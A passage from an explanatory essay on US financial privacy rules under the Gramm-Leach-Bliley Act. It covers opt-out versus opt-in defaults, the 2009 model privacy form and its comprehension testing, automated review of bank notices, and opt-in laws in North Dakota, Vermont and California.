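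The reviewers judged online convenience, a stricter standard than the law's. About a dozen of the 34 institutions in the bottom row let people opt out by toll-free number, which the regulation accepts as a reasonable method. Ten had no opt-out and did not rule out sharing. These tended to be small insurance or mortgage brokers, so they would have affected far fewer people than one large bank with an awkward form.

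Customers had to opt out separately at each institution, so even a reasonable procedure became tiresome. One person who wrote to the Clearinghouse spent two days going through files, then sent ten letters and made five calls. Others objected to giving their Social Security numbers on a form meant to keep their information private. One customer called the bank to opt out, found nobody who knew what that meant, and was offered a product called Privacy Guard for about $50 a year. More than 20 years later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2024) noted in a report on state privacy laws that the need to opt out at each institution was still drawing criticism.

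### The case that the default does not matter

Jeffrey Lacker, then director of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, took the low response largely at face value. He also made the stronger claim that the choice between opt-in and opt-out is irrelevant.

Lacker treats a bank's privacy policy as a feature of its accounts, much like a CD player in a car. A dealer can sell the player as an extra or include it and give a discount to people who do not want it. Either way, the people who value the player at more than it costs will end up with one. Similarly, a bank that profits from sharing data should be willing to pay customers for permission, perhaps with a lower fee or a better interest rate. The bank would pay them not to object under an opt-out rule, or to agree under an opt-in rule. The payment and each customer's choice can be the same under both rules. He thinks competition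 would produce this result even without a privacy law, because banks would offer high-privacy accounts to customers who wanted them.

The argument resembles one by the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if people can bargain at no cost, they will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them holds the legal right at the start. "Efficient" here means that data moves only when sharing it is worth more than keeping it private. The result depends on low transaction costs, meaning the time and trouble of finding out about a deal, understanding it and making it. Lacker considers these costs negligible for opting out, partly because the regulation requires banks to provide a reasonable method, so his argument that privacy laws matter little depends in part on a privacy law.

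He also considers what might stop the market from working. He argues that banks face competition and that sharing one customer's data affects nobody else, though the second claim is harder to maintain for AI training. Customers can seldom tell whether a bank has kept its promises, but he points out that a regulator enforcing a ban would have the same trouble.

He cites people's behavior as evidence. Only about 5% opted out, though many more told pollsters they were very concerned about privacy. Similar shares of households had joined the marketing industry's own lists for stopping sales calls (4.2%) and advertising mail (3.8%). He notes that polls rarely mention a price, so respondents can say yes to more privacy without giving anything up. If critics reply that people are just lazy, he answers that those people must value their privacy less than the small effort of protecting it.

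Banks did not seem to be paying anyone not to opt out. He infers from this that the data was not worth much, and market prices seemed to support that. Marketers could rent lists of people who had bought merchandise for 8 to 13 cents a name. But those prices may be a poor guide to the value of bank records. US Bancorp's deal with MemberWorks had brought in more than $4 per account before commission, although that price included usable account numbers.

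### The bargain in numbers

Lacker gives no example, but invented figures help show what his argument requires. Suppose that sharing a customer's data is worth $6 to a bank, and that Maria values her privacy at $10 while Tom values his at $2. It is then efficient for the bank to share Tom's data but not Maria's.

Suppose first that changing the default takes no effort. Under opt-out, the bank would pay Maria up to $6 not to object, but she wants at least $10, so she objects. Tom would also object if nobody paid him, since privacy is worth something to him and objecting is free, but the bank offers him $3 and he lets it share. Under opt-in, the bank makes the same offers. Maria refuses and Tom accepts, so the default makes no difference.

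Suppose changing the default costs the customer $12 in time and annoyance. Under opt-out, Maria would have to spend $12 worth of effort to protect $10 worth of privacy, so she does nothing. The bank gains $6 and she loses $10, leaving them together $4 worse off than if her data had stayed private. Under opt-in, Maria keeps her privacy without doing anything. But the bank would have to pay Tom at least $14 to cover his privacy and effort, and his data is worth only $6 to the bank. His data stays private, and together they miss out on a gain of $4.

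| Effort of changing the default | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bank shares Tom's data only | Bank shares Tom's data only |
| $12 | Bank shares both; wrong for Maria, $4 lost | Bank shares neither; wrong for Tom, $4 lost |

With one customer of each kind, the two defaults do equally badly. In a larger population where nobody changes the default, opt-out produces $6 of value per customer, and opt-in produces the average value that customers place on privacy. That average is $2.80 if there are nine Toms for every Maria, which makes opt-out better, and $9.20 if there are nine Marias for every Tom, which makes opt-in better.

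Nobody opts out in either population, although nine in ten customers in one would rather keep their data private than take $6 for it, and only one in ten in the other would. A customer's failure to opt out is evidence only that they value privacy at less than the effort of objecting, and only if they knew about the choice.

The bank's failure to pay anyone is no more informative. In the $12 case, it has data worth $6 per customer but no reason to pay Maria or Tom, because neither was going to object. Lacker's low list prices could also support either side. If a bank earns only 10 cents from sharing a customer's details, an average customer who values privacy at 11 cents would be better off under opt-in.

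He has a good reply, which is that the effort of objecting also limits the harm. If objecting takes 50 cents' worth of trouble, anyone who knowingly stays silent loses at most 50 cents. This was probably roughly true of customers who had read a clear notice with a toll-free number. The limit does not apply to people who never saw the notice or misread it.

Default rules could also affect competition. In *Default Options and Social Welfare*, the economists Degryse and Bouckaert model a market over two periods and find that consumers' tendency to stick with the default changes what firms can learn about customers, how they set prices and whether new firms enter. In their model, fewer firms enter under opt-out because competition is harsher.

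### Making the bank do the explaining

The $12 of effort was fixed in the example, but in practice the bank has a good deal of control over it. The bank profits from making it tedious to object under opt-out, but from making it easy to agree under opt-in. Suppose that under an opt-in rule the bank puts a clear question on its account-opening form and cuts the effort to $1. It can then offer Tom $4, which covers his effort and his loss of privacy and still leaves the bank with a profit. Maria says no, so opt-in now produces the right outcome for both customers with $1 of effort.

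*The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, Information Privacy, and the Limits of Default Rules* (Janger and Schwartz, 2002) uses the term "information-forcing" for defaults based on roughly this reasoning. The idea comes from contract law. When one side knows much more than the other, lawmakers can set the default against the better-informed side, which then has to ask for what it wants and should reveal what it knows in the process. A bank knows which companies receive its customers' data and what it earns from them, but its customers don't. In a later article that Willis quotes, Schwartz preferred opt-in for personal data because it would "place pressure on the better-informed party to disclose" how it would use the data.

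GLBA requires banks to explain their data sharing, but they benefit when customers ignore the explanation. An opt-in law would give banks a commercial reason to get customers' attention, though not necessarily to inform them. A bank that needs consent might prefer to advertise the benefits of sharing without mentioning who buys the data.

### The cost of asking

*The Economics of “Opt-Out” Versus “Opt-In” Privacy Rules*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, defends opt-out without assuming that bargaining is costless. It accepts that people often misunderstand privacy policies, that obtaining consent takes time and money, and that sharing data can benefit people outside the deal. ITIF argues that the default therefore matters, and that lawmakers should choose the cheaper one.

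Its best evidence is about the cost of getting people to answer a request for consent. In 1997 the telephone company US West tried to get customers' permission to use their calling records for marketing. It needed an average of 4.8 calls per household and concluded that opt-in was not commercially viable. A study of child immunisation records in Texas estimated that asking every family for consent would cost about $1.4 million a year, compared with $110,000 for an opt-out system. Opt-in can also lead to more junk mail. The credit card company MBNA used personal data to cut a list of 800 million prospects to 400 million, and without that data it would have had to approach all of them.

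ITIF also argues that many uses of data help everyone, for example by tracking disease or reducing traffic. It says too few people will opt in, because those who do bear any loss of privacy themselves but share the benefit with the whole population. This argument is serious when applied to health records but weaker for the sharing that GLBA's opt-out covers, since a list of mortgage customers mainly benefits the bank and the furniture shop that buys it.

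These figures cover only the costs to companies. An opt-out rule also takes small amounts of time and effort from customers, such as the Clearinghouse's correspondent, who spent two days and wrote ten letters. If only 5% of customers object, their total burden may still be smaller than the cost of asking everyone, but part of that saving comes from not finding out what the other 95% want.

ITIF takes the 5% opt-out rate as a sign that most people will share information in exchange for something of value. That is hard to reconcile with its own point that many people do not read or understand privacy notices. The banks also do not seem to have offered their customers anything in exchange.

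In one experiment, researchers gave people a choice between a $10 gift card that kept their purchases private and a $12 card that did not. When asked to give up privacy for an extra $2, 52% refused, but when asked to give up $2 for privacy, only 10% accepted. This result complicates every side's argument in the dispute. If someone values her privacy at $10 when she already has it and at $2 when she has to ask for it, then privacy has no fixed value for a market to discover, and the default helps create the preference it was supposed to serve.

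### When companies oppose the default

Willis agrees that the financial opt-out failed to produce informed choices, but she doubts that reversing the default would be enough. Companies can make a default harder to leave if it suits them, or rush customers into changing it if it doesn't.

She collected examples of how banks and insurers keep customers from opting out. One warned that people who opted out might have to repeat information and have their phone calls transferred more often. Another put promises to safeguard privacy at the top of a page that led to a notice in which it reserved the right to share as much as the law allowed. Reminders that customers could object "at any time" were accurate, but they also gave customers a reason to put it off.

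Her main evidence that opt-in can fail comes from overdrafts. When a customer spends more than the account holds, a bank may cover the payment and charge a substantial fee. In 2009 federal regulators adopted a rule barring banks from charging these fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service. The regulators expected most people to stay with the protective default. Banks responded with letters, phone calls, pitches from branch staff and buttons on cash machines. They called the service "account protector" or "courtesy pay", and told existing customers not to lose it.

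Willis concludes that most of the people the rule was meant for, low-income customers who overdrew often, appear to have agreed to the fees. Many had the facts wrong. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, 60% of those who agreed said an important reason was to avoid a fee when the bank declined their card, although there was no such fee. An important reason for 64% was to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not cover. Almost half agreed at least partly to stop the marketing. In *When Nudges Fail*, which examines the case at greater length, Willis warns that the people who leave a protective default may be those who would gain most from keeping it.

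Some customers presumably wanted the service, since it can help someone stranded at a petrol station. But a choice based on mistakes about fees and cheques is hard to call informed. In the earlier example, a bank that needs Maria's consent might persuade her that sharing protects her account, and she would then agree to sharing that costs her $10 and earns the bank $6.

Opt-in rules do not always fail like this. Swire reports that states could release driving-licence records for marketing unless drivers objected, until Congress changed the rules in 1999 to require drivers' consent. By the time he wrote, no state had asked for it. The difference is probably due to money. Banks earned a lot from overdraft fees, so they worked hard to get customers to opt in, whereas licensing offices apparently did not think the income from releasing records was worth the effort. An opt-in rule for bank data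 could turn out either way, depending on how much the data was worth to the bank.

### Whether the notices changed the banks

Swire thought that both sides were making too much of the opt-out rate, because each would have used either a low or a high rate to argue for what it already wanted. The rate was low, and the industry said that customers did not care, while privacy advocates said that the notices were bad. He predicted that if it had been high, the industry would have complained that the law was disrupting business, and the advocates would have said that people obviously cared.

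He had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy while Congress was passing GLBA, and he defended the notices on other grounds. To write one, a bank had to find out where its customers' data went, which many had never done. Some found practices they decided to stop. The long, legalistic text annoyed customers, but it was useful because a bank has to know its practices to describe them in detail, and regulators can hold it to what it wrote. He argued that the notices would have been worthwhile even if no customers had opted out.

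He compared GLBA to an environmental law that prevents big toxic spills but not small leaks, with US Bancorp's sale of customer records as an example of a big spill. After GLBA, a similar deal would have to get past lawyers, bank examiners and often a chief privacy officer, a job that hardly existed before 1999. He expected smaller disclosures to continue, especially through the joint-marketing exception, which he wanted Congress to repeal. He also proposed a short notice alongside the long one, an idea that anticipated the standard form regulators adopted in 2009.

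His evidence came mainly from conversations with people in the industry, and he had helped to shape the law he was defending. Bankers gave similar accounts in public. Belew said the rules had made information management more centralised, where before it had been scattered around each company. But IBM, Microsoft and AT&T were appointing privacy officers at about the same time, so GLBA was probably not the only cause. A bank that knows where its data goes may also decide to sell more of it.

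### Telling indifference from friction

Indifferent customers and frustrated ones both leave the opt-out form blank. To tell them apart, researchers need to change how much effort opting out takes or what information customers get, and see whether the opt-out rate changes.

The closest thing to such a test involves sales calls. Lacker had pointed out that only about 4% of households were on the marketing industry's do-not-call list. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission opened a national registry, which people could join with one free call or a short online form. According to Willis, people registered ten million numbers in the first four days, and by 2007 about 72% of Americans had signed up. The default had not changed, since telemarketers could still call anyone who did nothing. The 4% had evidently understated how many people minded the calls.

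The registry was easier to use than the older list, applied to far more companies and received much more publicity. Sales calls also interrupt people, whereas data sharing happens out of sight, so a registry for bank data might attract much less interest. The episode shows that a low opt-out rate can hide a widespread preference for opting out, but not that this happened with the 2001 privacy notices.

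Driving-licence records offer a weaker comparison. State officials told Swire that rates under the old opt-out rule ranged from the low single digits to about 20%. Attitudes to privacy probably do not vary that much from state to state, so some of the difference may come from how each state presented the choice. That is a guess, since Swire does not describe the forms.

Other evidence suggests that people were indifferent. In an experiment described by ITIF, people were just as willing to give a dating app sensitive information, including their sexual history, when its policy said it would sell the data as when the policy was more protective. Reading the policy made no difference. If bank customers behave the same way, better notices would not have raised the opt-out rate much. But the result may not apply to banks, because people join dating apps to disclose things about themselves.

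A bank could have learned more by asking a random sample of its customers to choose, with neither option preselected. It could also have contacted people who had ignored the notice, told them which companies had received their data, and offered to stop the sharing with a single click. If people still declined the offer, that would be good evidence for Lacker's view, particularly if they could also explain that ignoring the notice had allowed the sharing.

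The simplest way to test whether effort kept people from opting out would have been to vary the 2001 mailing. A bank could have sent a random half of its customers a stamped reply card with one box to tick, and told the other half to write in for a form. If 5% of each half had opted out, effort would not have explained the low rate. If 20% had opted out with the reply card and 5% without it, the paperwork would have stopped about 15 in every 100 customers in the second half from opting out.

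## The standard privacy form of 2009

In 2008 US regulators ran a controlled test of privacy notices, which banks had not done in 2001. The test measured how well people understood the notices, not how many would opt out. It helped to produce a two-page standard form that many banks still use. The form did not change the default, so customers who ignored it were still treated as agreeing to the same data sharing as before.

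### Replacing the old notices

Eight agencies published the form and their reasons for it in the Federal Register as *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009). They had found several problems with the notices that companies wrote themselves. Some companies put the notice inside long terms and conditions. Others opened with assurances about how much they valued privacy, which drew attention away from what they shared. Some wrote "We do not sell your information to third parties" where the agencies thought it might mislead.

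Six of the agencies began a research project in 2004 and hired Kleimann Communication Group to design a better form. In 2006, Congress ordered the agencies to produce a short form that was easy to understand and would let people compare companies. Consumer advocates and other supporters of the form also wanted an opt-in default and a single place to opt out of everything, like the do-not-call registry. But Congress had asked only for a form, and the agencies adopted neither proposal.

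Kleimann's designers had to use neutral wording that did not steer readers towards any decision, and they avoided provocative words even to get attention, according to the project summary released by the Office of Thrift Supervision (2006). In tests, consumers took the heading "privacy policy" to mean that the company did not share their information, which put them off reading further. The phrase "as permitted by law" confused and worried them. The designers dropped both phrases and titled the form "What does [name of company] do with your personal information?"

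### The seven rows

A table fills the middle of the first page. The left column lists reasons financial companies can share personal information, the next shows whether this company does so, and the last shows whether the customer can limit it. Companies must list every reason, even those that do not apply to them, except the sixth, which is optional. The examples below are based on Anna's bank from the earlier illustration.

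| Reason for sharing | Legal right to limit it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company's everyday business | No | Sending card payments to a processor |
| 2. The company's own marketing | No | Giving addresses to a firm that posts the bank's advertisements |
| 3. Joint marketing with other financial companies | No | Giving mortgage details to an insurer for a joint offer |
| 4. Affiliates' everyday business, using records of transactions and experiences | No | Giving card purchases to the bank's brokerage |
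| 5. Affiliates' everyday business, using information about creditworthiness | Yes | Giving the brokerage the income stated on a loan application |
| 6. Marketing by affiliates | Yes | Letting the brokerage use card purchases to choose whom to approach |
| 7. Marketing by nonaffiliates | Yes | Selling a list of mortgage customers to a furniture shop |

A company may offer more choice than the law requires, for example by letting customers refuse its own marketing. As with the older notices, a "yes" in the middle column may mean only that the company wants to keep the option of sharing.

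Companies that offer an opt-out add a box headed "To limit our sharing", with a telephone number, a web address or a mail-in form. The agencies chose "limit" because no customer can stop all sharing. They also urged companies to identify people by a random code printed on the notice instead of a Social Security number, which had deterred some people in 2001. The second page has definitions, answers to common questions and space for information about state law.

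Companies don't have to use the form, but one that uses it correctly gets a safe harbour, meaning that its notice automatically satisfies the law's requirements for content. In return, the company must leave out slogans, pictures and any explanation of the benefits of sharing. The safe harbour does not cover the accuracy of the company's answers, so a bank that writes "no" in the seventh row and then sells a customer list is as legally exposed as it would be without the form. The agencies also withdrew the safe harbour for their older sample clauses, which many companies had been copying into their notices, so those companies had a reason to switch to the form.

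Many larger companies complained that the table was too simple to describe their actual practices and made them look reckless, and some predicted high opt-out rates. Several small banks welcomed it. Their customers had been demanding an end to all sharing, even the kind needed to run an account, and the first row helped the banks explain why that wasn't possible.

### The shopping-mall test

Levy and Hastak (2008), in *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*, analysed interviews with 1,032 adults in shopping malls in five cities. Each person saw notices from three invented banks, two at a time, all in the same style, which was randomly chosen from four. Mars Bank shared the least and offered no opt-out. Neptune Bank shared the most and offered the most opt-outs, and Mercury Bank was in between. Even if a customer used every opt-out, Neptune would still have shared more of their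 information than either of the other banks.

The four styles of notice were Kleimann's table, the same content in prose, a composite of the notices companies were then sending, and a short notice assembled from the sample clauses. The interviewer asked people which bank they would choose and why, then asked factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "don't know" scored 0. People answered each factual question once for each of two pairs of banks, so scores on a question could range from −2 to 2.

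| Measure | Table | Prose | Existing style | Sample clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the bank that shared less and correctly gave that as the reason (first pair) | 40.6% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 25.9% |
| Which bank shares more? | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Which bank shares more after every opt-out? | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Which bank offers an opt-out? | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Found the two ways to opt out (average) | 58.2% | 59.4% | 63.4% | 76.3% |

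The table did much better than the existing style on the first three measures. Since the prose version had the same content, the layout must have helped. Levy and Hastak think seeing every possible kind of sharing gave people something to compare each bank against.

The third measure was the hardest, and even people with the table got it wrong about as often as right. Someone guessing among "the first bank", "the second bank" and "both equally" would average about −0.7. Readers of the existing style scored −1.0, which suggests that they had the wrong idea rather than that they were guessing. They may have assumed that a bank with more opt-outs would share less.

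Some people chose the bank that shared more because it offered more opt-outs. Only 17% of them liked the idea of banks sharing their information with outside companies, compared with 32% of those who chose such a bank for other reasons. Levy and Hastak concluded that many in the first group may have thought they were choosing more privacy. Opt-outs can thus make a company look protective even though it offers them because it shares so much.

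The table had two weaknesses. More of its readers wrongly believed that Mars Bank offered an opt-out. Levy and Hastak suggest that these people thought "the opportunity to limit or to opt out" included choosing a bank that shared little. This explanation is plausible, particularly because the body of the table notice never used the term "opt out", but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. The table's readers also found the contact details less easily than readers of the sample-clause notice, which was generally less than half as long. The agencies responded by moving the opt-out details to the first page. Kleimann checked the new layout in another round of interviews in early 2009, described in the FTC's *Financial Privacy Notice*.

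People rated all four styles about equally easy to understand, although their answers showed large differences in how well they understood them. This casts further doubt on the 2001 poll in which most readers said they had understood their notices.

The style also made no difference to people's attitudes. On average, they disliked sharing with affiliates and disliked sharing with outside companies even more. The agencies cited this finding in reply to companies that feared customers would react badly to the table. But it is weak evidence about future opt-out rates, because people who already dislike sharing may be more likely to opt out once they understand how.

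The interview setting also made people more likely to read the notices. The interviewer handed them over, asked people to read them, and left them on the table during the questions. At home, a customer could throw the notice away unopened, as many did in 2001.

### Reading thousands of notices by machine

The Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed 100 financial companies' privacy policies in 2001. With a standard form, a computer program could read thousands, because the answer to each question was always in the same place.

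Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Giovanni Leon and Blase Ur of Carnegie Mellon University wrote such a program. It took lists of banks and credit unions from three federal agencies, searched Google for each institution's form and copied the answers into a database. Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies* (2016) reported that they looked for forms from 19,329 institutions and found 6,191, or about a third. Some of the others may have used the form but sent it only by post or put it where the search did not reach.

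Larger banks generally shared more. The researchers emphasised that practices varied enough that someone unhappy with one bank could probably find a more protective one nearby. They put the results on a public website where people could compare banks in their area without collecting a dozen notices themselves, which few would have done.

The program also found about 100 institutions, roughly 2%, that appeared to be breaking the law. On their forms, they reported sharing data for one of the last three reasons in the table but told customers they could not limit it. In an earlier, smaller round, the researchers had found 24 such cases and contacted the institutions. Some replied that the form misstated their actual practices. If so, they had not shared data illegally, but they had misinformed customers about their rights.

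Regulators could have run a similar search, but federal examiners did not routinely check compliance with GLBA's privacy rules between 2014 and 2018, because they considered most institutions low-risk, according to the GAO's *Consumer Privacy* (2020), an audit report for Congress. The violations they found were mostly minor.

Ordinary privacy policies have no fixed format, so analyzing them takes a lot of work. The Usable Privacy Policy Project, a research group that also took part in the bank study, had three law students read and label each of 115 website policies, which took hundreds of hours. The group later trained software to label about 7,000 policies. Software now handles free-form text much better, so a standard layout matters less for collecting answers, but companies using a standard form still have to answer the same questions.

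### Fewer annual notices

The better form did not reduce the number of notices. GLBA required one a year for every customer, including those with nothing to opt out of. ITIF's *Bank Privacy Notices Cost Consumers Over $700M Annually* (2012) argued that this was a waste, since most people had probably never read their bank's policy. Its figure of over $700 million a year is close to the top of the earlier estimates of postage, which were probably too high.

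From 2014, regulators allowed a cheaper way to deliver the annual notice. Companies that limited their sharing and met other conditions could post it online, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Proposes to Amend Gramm-Leach-Bliley Rule*. In December 2015, Congress went further and excused many companies from sending annual notices at all. The provision was titled "Eliminate Privacy Notice Confusion", according to the National Law Review's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Issues Final Rule Creating Exception*.

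According to the CFPB's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Updates Regulation P*, a company qualifies if it shares information only in ways that customers have no right to opt out of and has not changed its practices since its last notice. New customers still get an initial notice.

The case for the exception is fairly strong. Yearly letters that offer no choice cost money, and people who get them learn to ignore such letters, including the ones that do offer a choice. The exception may also encourage some companies to give up the kinds of sharing that would require a mailing. The main drawback is that a bank can share data for joint marketing and still qualify, so its customers may hear about the arrangement only once, when they open an account.

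### What the form leaves out

The form is short partly because it omits a lot. Regulation P gives 24 examples of types of personal information that companies may collect and share, but a company lists only six on the form, as Fox Rothschild's *GAO Recommends Updating Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act Privacy Notice* points out. GAO thought the form gave too limited a view of what companies collected and who received it, and recommended an update. The CFPB said it would consider one but would have to write the new rule jointly with other agencies. The CFPB had not reviewed the form before then because it had heard no complaints.

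The form's rows also deal mainly with sharing. A bank that trained its own model on customers' records, without sharing them, would have no row in which to report it. Members of Congress have proposed adding AI to the notice.

Many banks also publish privacy policies besides the form. Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, collected policies from 2,069 of the largest US banks and found that 45.3% had more than one, such as a separate policy for a website or app. Of those banks, 55.2% (about a quarter of all the banks in the study) stated on the GLBA form that they did not share with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy.

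Both statements can be true because the GLBA form covers information connected with a financial product, while a website policy may cover advertising cookies that track anyone who visits the site. A customer who reads only the form would still get the wrong impression, and a clearer form can make reading anything else seem less necessary. Xian and colleagues found a lower rate of apparent legal violations on the forms than Cranor's team had found about ten years earlier, but they also found that most banks still made opting out burdensome.

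The form left in place the exceptions that had limited customers' choices from the start. Sheng and Cranor (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation*, had found that large banks and credit card companies did little more than the law required. They shared extensively with affiliates and used the exceptions to share with outside companies without offering customers a choice. The form made these practices easier to see, but they remained legal.

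No opt-out rate from after 2009 has been found to compare with the 5% usually quoted for 2001, so it is unclear whether better notices led more people to object. Customers could also have moved to a bank that shared less, which the form made easier to find. But the people in the shopping malls chose between banks with identical products and interest rates. Real customers must also weigh fees, branches and the trouble of moving an account, and many may decide that privacy is not worth it.

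## States that required consent

The 2009 form kept the federal default, but Senator Sarbanes's 1999 amendment had let states require consent instead. In June 2001 the Federal Trade Commission described GLBA's protections as a "floor" that states could exceed, according to the American Land Title Association's *North Dakota Financial Privacy Law Is Not Preempted* (2001).

Few states required financial companies to get customers' consent before sharing their data. Nearly 40 states considered stricter financial privacy bills in 2000 and about half as many did in 2001, but no legislature passed a comprehensive one, according to the industry lawyer John Dugan's 2002 testimony in the Senate Banking Committee's *Financial Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2003). Dugan's clients wanted a single national standard, an idea that recent bills in Congress have revived. North Dakota still ended up with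 opt-in rules through a referendum, Vermont through a regulator's decision, and California through the threat of a ballot initiative.

### North Dakota

North Dakota required banks to get written permission long before GLBA. State Representative Jim Kasper told the Senate Banking Committee that the law dated from 1985, that banks had asked for it, and that a 1997 amendment let them share data with affiliates. In 2001 banks and credit unions persuaded the legislature to replace it with an opt-out modelled on GLBA. Kasper said their lobbyists claimed that the state had to change its law to comply with GLBA, which was untrue, and that residents might otherwise be unable to use cash machines and credit cards. Kasper was not a neutral source, since he had opposed the bill and sold insurance in competition with banks.

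A volunteer group called Protect Our Privacy sought a popular vote on the new law and collected more than 17,000 signatures in a state of about 640,000 people. Its leader, Charlene Nelson, ran the campaign from her kitchen table, according to The Nation's *Going Down the Road*, an opinion column that supported her.

The banks' television advertisement showed a wall sealing off the state border and a sign reading "CLOSED for business!" Governor John Hoeven, a former banker, also opposed repeal. He said it would complicate efforts to expand financial services jobs, according to the Associated Press' *North Dakotans Vote to Tighten Privacy for Bank Customers* (2002). Three banks employed more than 1,500 people at service centres in Fargo. The banks also insisted they were not selling customer information to outside companies, so they struggled to explain why they needed the new law.

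Their opponents could point to US Bancorp, which had agreed to pay $2.9 million to settle a suit on behalf of more than 32,000 North Dakota customers whose data it had sold to telemarketers. Wetzel (2002) interviewed one of those customers, Jane Junkert, for *North Dakota to vote on how banks can use financial data*. Junkert, who had received $5,000, said that people could "just about read your whole life" from a bank statement.

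The banks' side spent far more. According to Kasper, its first campaign filing showed $129,000 raised, compared with $2,800 for the repeal campaign. The ACLU then gave the repeal campaign $25,000 for radio advertisements, but said the banks had still outspent it by at least six to one. The Nation put the banks' money at $150,000, five times what their opponents raised. These figures all come from the banks' critics, but they roughly agree.

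On 11 June 2002, North Dakota voters rejected the opt-out law by 87,446 to 31,805, or 73% to 27%, according to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Financial Information Disclosure, Referred Measure 2 (2002)*. It was the first statewide vote on financial privacy in the US.

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that customers ignored the 2001 notices because they did not care. Lacker had dismissed polls on privacy because they rarely mention what people would have to give up for it. North Dakotans had heard that opt-in would lead to job losses, and most of those who voted chose it anyway, though many may not have believed the warning.

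These voters were not a representative sample. Fewer than 27% of voting-age residents voted in the election, according to ThinkAdvisor's *N.D. Voters Kill Opt-Out Info-Sharing Law* (2002), so about 18% of voting-age residents voted for opt-in. That is still well above the 5% of customers nationally who are thought to have opted out. Some of the difference must come from effort, since a voter could change the default at every bank in the state with one mark on a ballot, and many were at the polling station for the primary anyway.

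The current text of the North Dakota Century Code's *Disclosure of Customer Information* requires a bank to get the customer's signed, written consent before sharing their data, and the bank may not make consent a condition of doing business. Customers can limit their consent to particular data, recipients or periods. Banks also need consent for joint marketing, which GLBA's opt-out does not cover. A bank that intentionally breaks the rules owes the customer the greater of $1,000 or the actual loss, whereas GLBA gives customers no right to sue. Banks may still share data with affiliates, and the referendum did not affect insurers or securities firms.

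### Vermont

Vermont's financial regulator issued opt-in rules in 2001. Dugan pointed out that the state's legislature had earlier declined to tighten the law and that opponents had sued, arguing that the regulator had exceeded its authority. The rules are still in force.

State consent laws close a gap in the federal ban on giving telemarketers account numbers, which still allows banks to share encrypted numbers. Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, told the Senate Banking Committee that encryption offers little protection. The telemarketer tells the bank that a customer has agreed to buy something, and the bank decodes the number and charges the account. Most people signal that they have agreed to pay by giving a card number, but in these sales the customer never has to give one.

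Minnesota's attorney general, Mike Hatch, who had sued US Bancorp, described one bank subsidiary that processed 173,543 cancellations of products sold this way in 13 months. In 55% of those cancellations, the customer said the charge was unauthorised. Hatch's office was receiving as many complaints about the practice as it had before GLBA. Vermont's rules forbid banks, insurers and securities firms from sharing encrypted numbers that would let telemarketers charge an account.

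Vermont also requires a bank to get consent before it gives an affiliate information from a customer's credit report, whereas federal law requires only an opt-out. Other states can't copy this rule because the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) overrides most state laws on sharing between affiliates. Congress exempted Vermont in 1996 because its law already existed. Even in Vermont, a bank doesn't need consent to give affiliates its own records of a customer's transactions.

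National banks generally comply with Vermont's opt-in rule without asking anyone to opt in. Many state in their privacy notices that they automatically treat customers with Vermont addresses as having opted out. This takes little extra work because the banks already have systems for recording objections. Janger and Schwartz's argument about information-forcing defaults implies that an opt-in rule would lead banks to explain their data sharing more clearly, but the rule has not had that effect on these banks because they don't seek consent. Vermont has only about 600,000 residents, so the banks probably decided that their consent was not worth the cost of asking for it.

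### California

By September 2002, California's legislature had considered a stricter financial privacy law three years in a row without passing one. Privacy groups then threatened to put the question to voters through a ballot initiative, and North Dakota's vote made the threat credible. Chris Larsen, the chairman of the online lender E-Loan, put up $1 million of his own money to collect signatures, according to Kasper, who had travelled to California to lobby for the bill. In August 2003, after the signatures had been collected, the legislature passed the California Financial Information Privacy Act, known as SB1, and the initiative's supporters dropped it.

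SB1, which took effect in July 2004, was a compromise. Banks need a customer's consent before sharing data with most outside companies, but they only have to offer an opt-out before sharing it with affiliates. The law also lets customers opt out of joint marketing with outside financial companies.

Three trade associations sued, challenging only California's affiliate rule. GLBA allowed the rule, but the FCRA's limit on state laws was a separate obstacle. That limit was due to expire at the start of 2004, but Congress made it permanent in 2003. A federal trial court upheld the rule in June 2004. McMahon recounts in *Developments in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act During 2005-06* that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision a year later.

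The appeal depended on the meaning of "information" in the FCRA. The judges read it as facts about a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life that a company uses or collects to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. California could not restrict affiliates' sharing of such information. The case went back to the trial court, which found that no part of the affiliate rule could survive. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and restored the rule for information outside that definition.

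If Anna, the bank customer in the earlier example, lived in California, she could therefore probably stop her bank from sharing records of her card purchases with its brokerage for marketing, which federal law does not let her do. But she could not use the state law to stop an affiliated lender from receiving the same records to decide whether to offer her a loan.

| What the bank shares | Federal rule | North Dakota | Vermont | California |
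|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data, with an unrelated company for its own marketing | Opt-out | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in |
| Customer data, with an outside financial company for joint marketing | No choice | Opt-in | No choice for names, contact details and transactions | Opt-out |
| Account history, with an affiliate | No choice, but an opt-out from marketing use | Same as federal | Same as federal | Opt-out, except for credit and similar decisions |
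| Credit reports, with an affiliate | Opt-out | Same as federal | Opt-in | Same as federal |

### What the industry expected opt-in to cost

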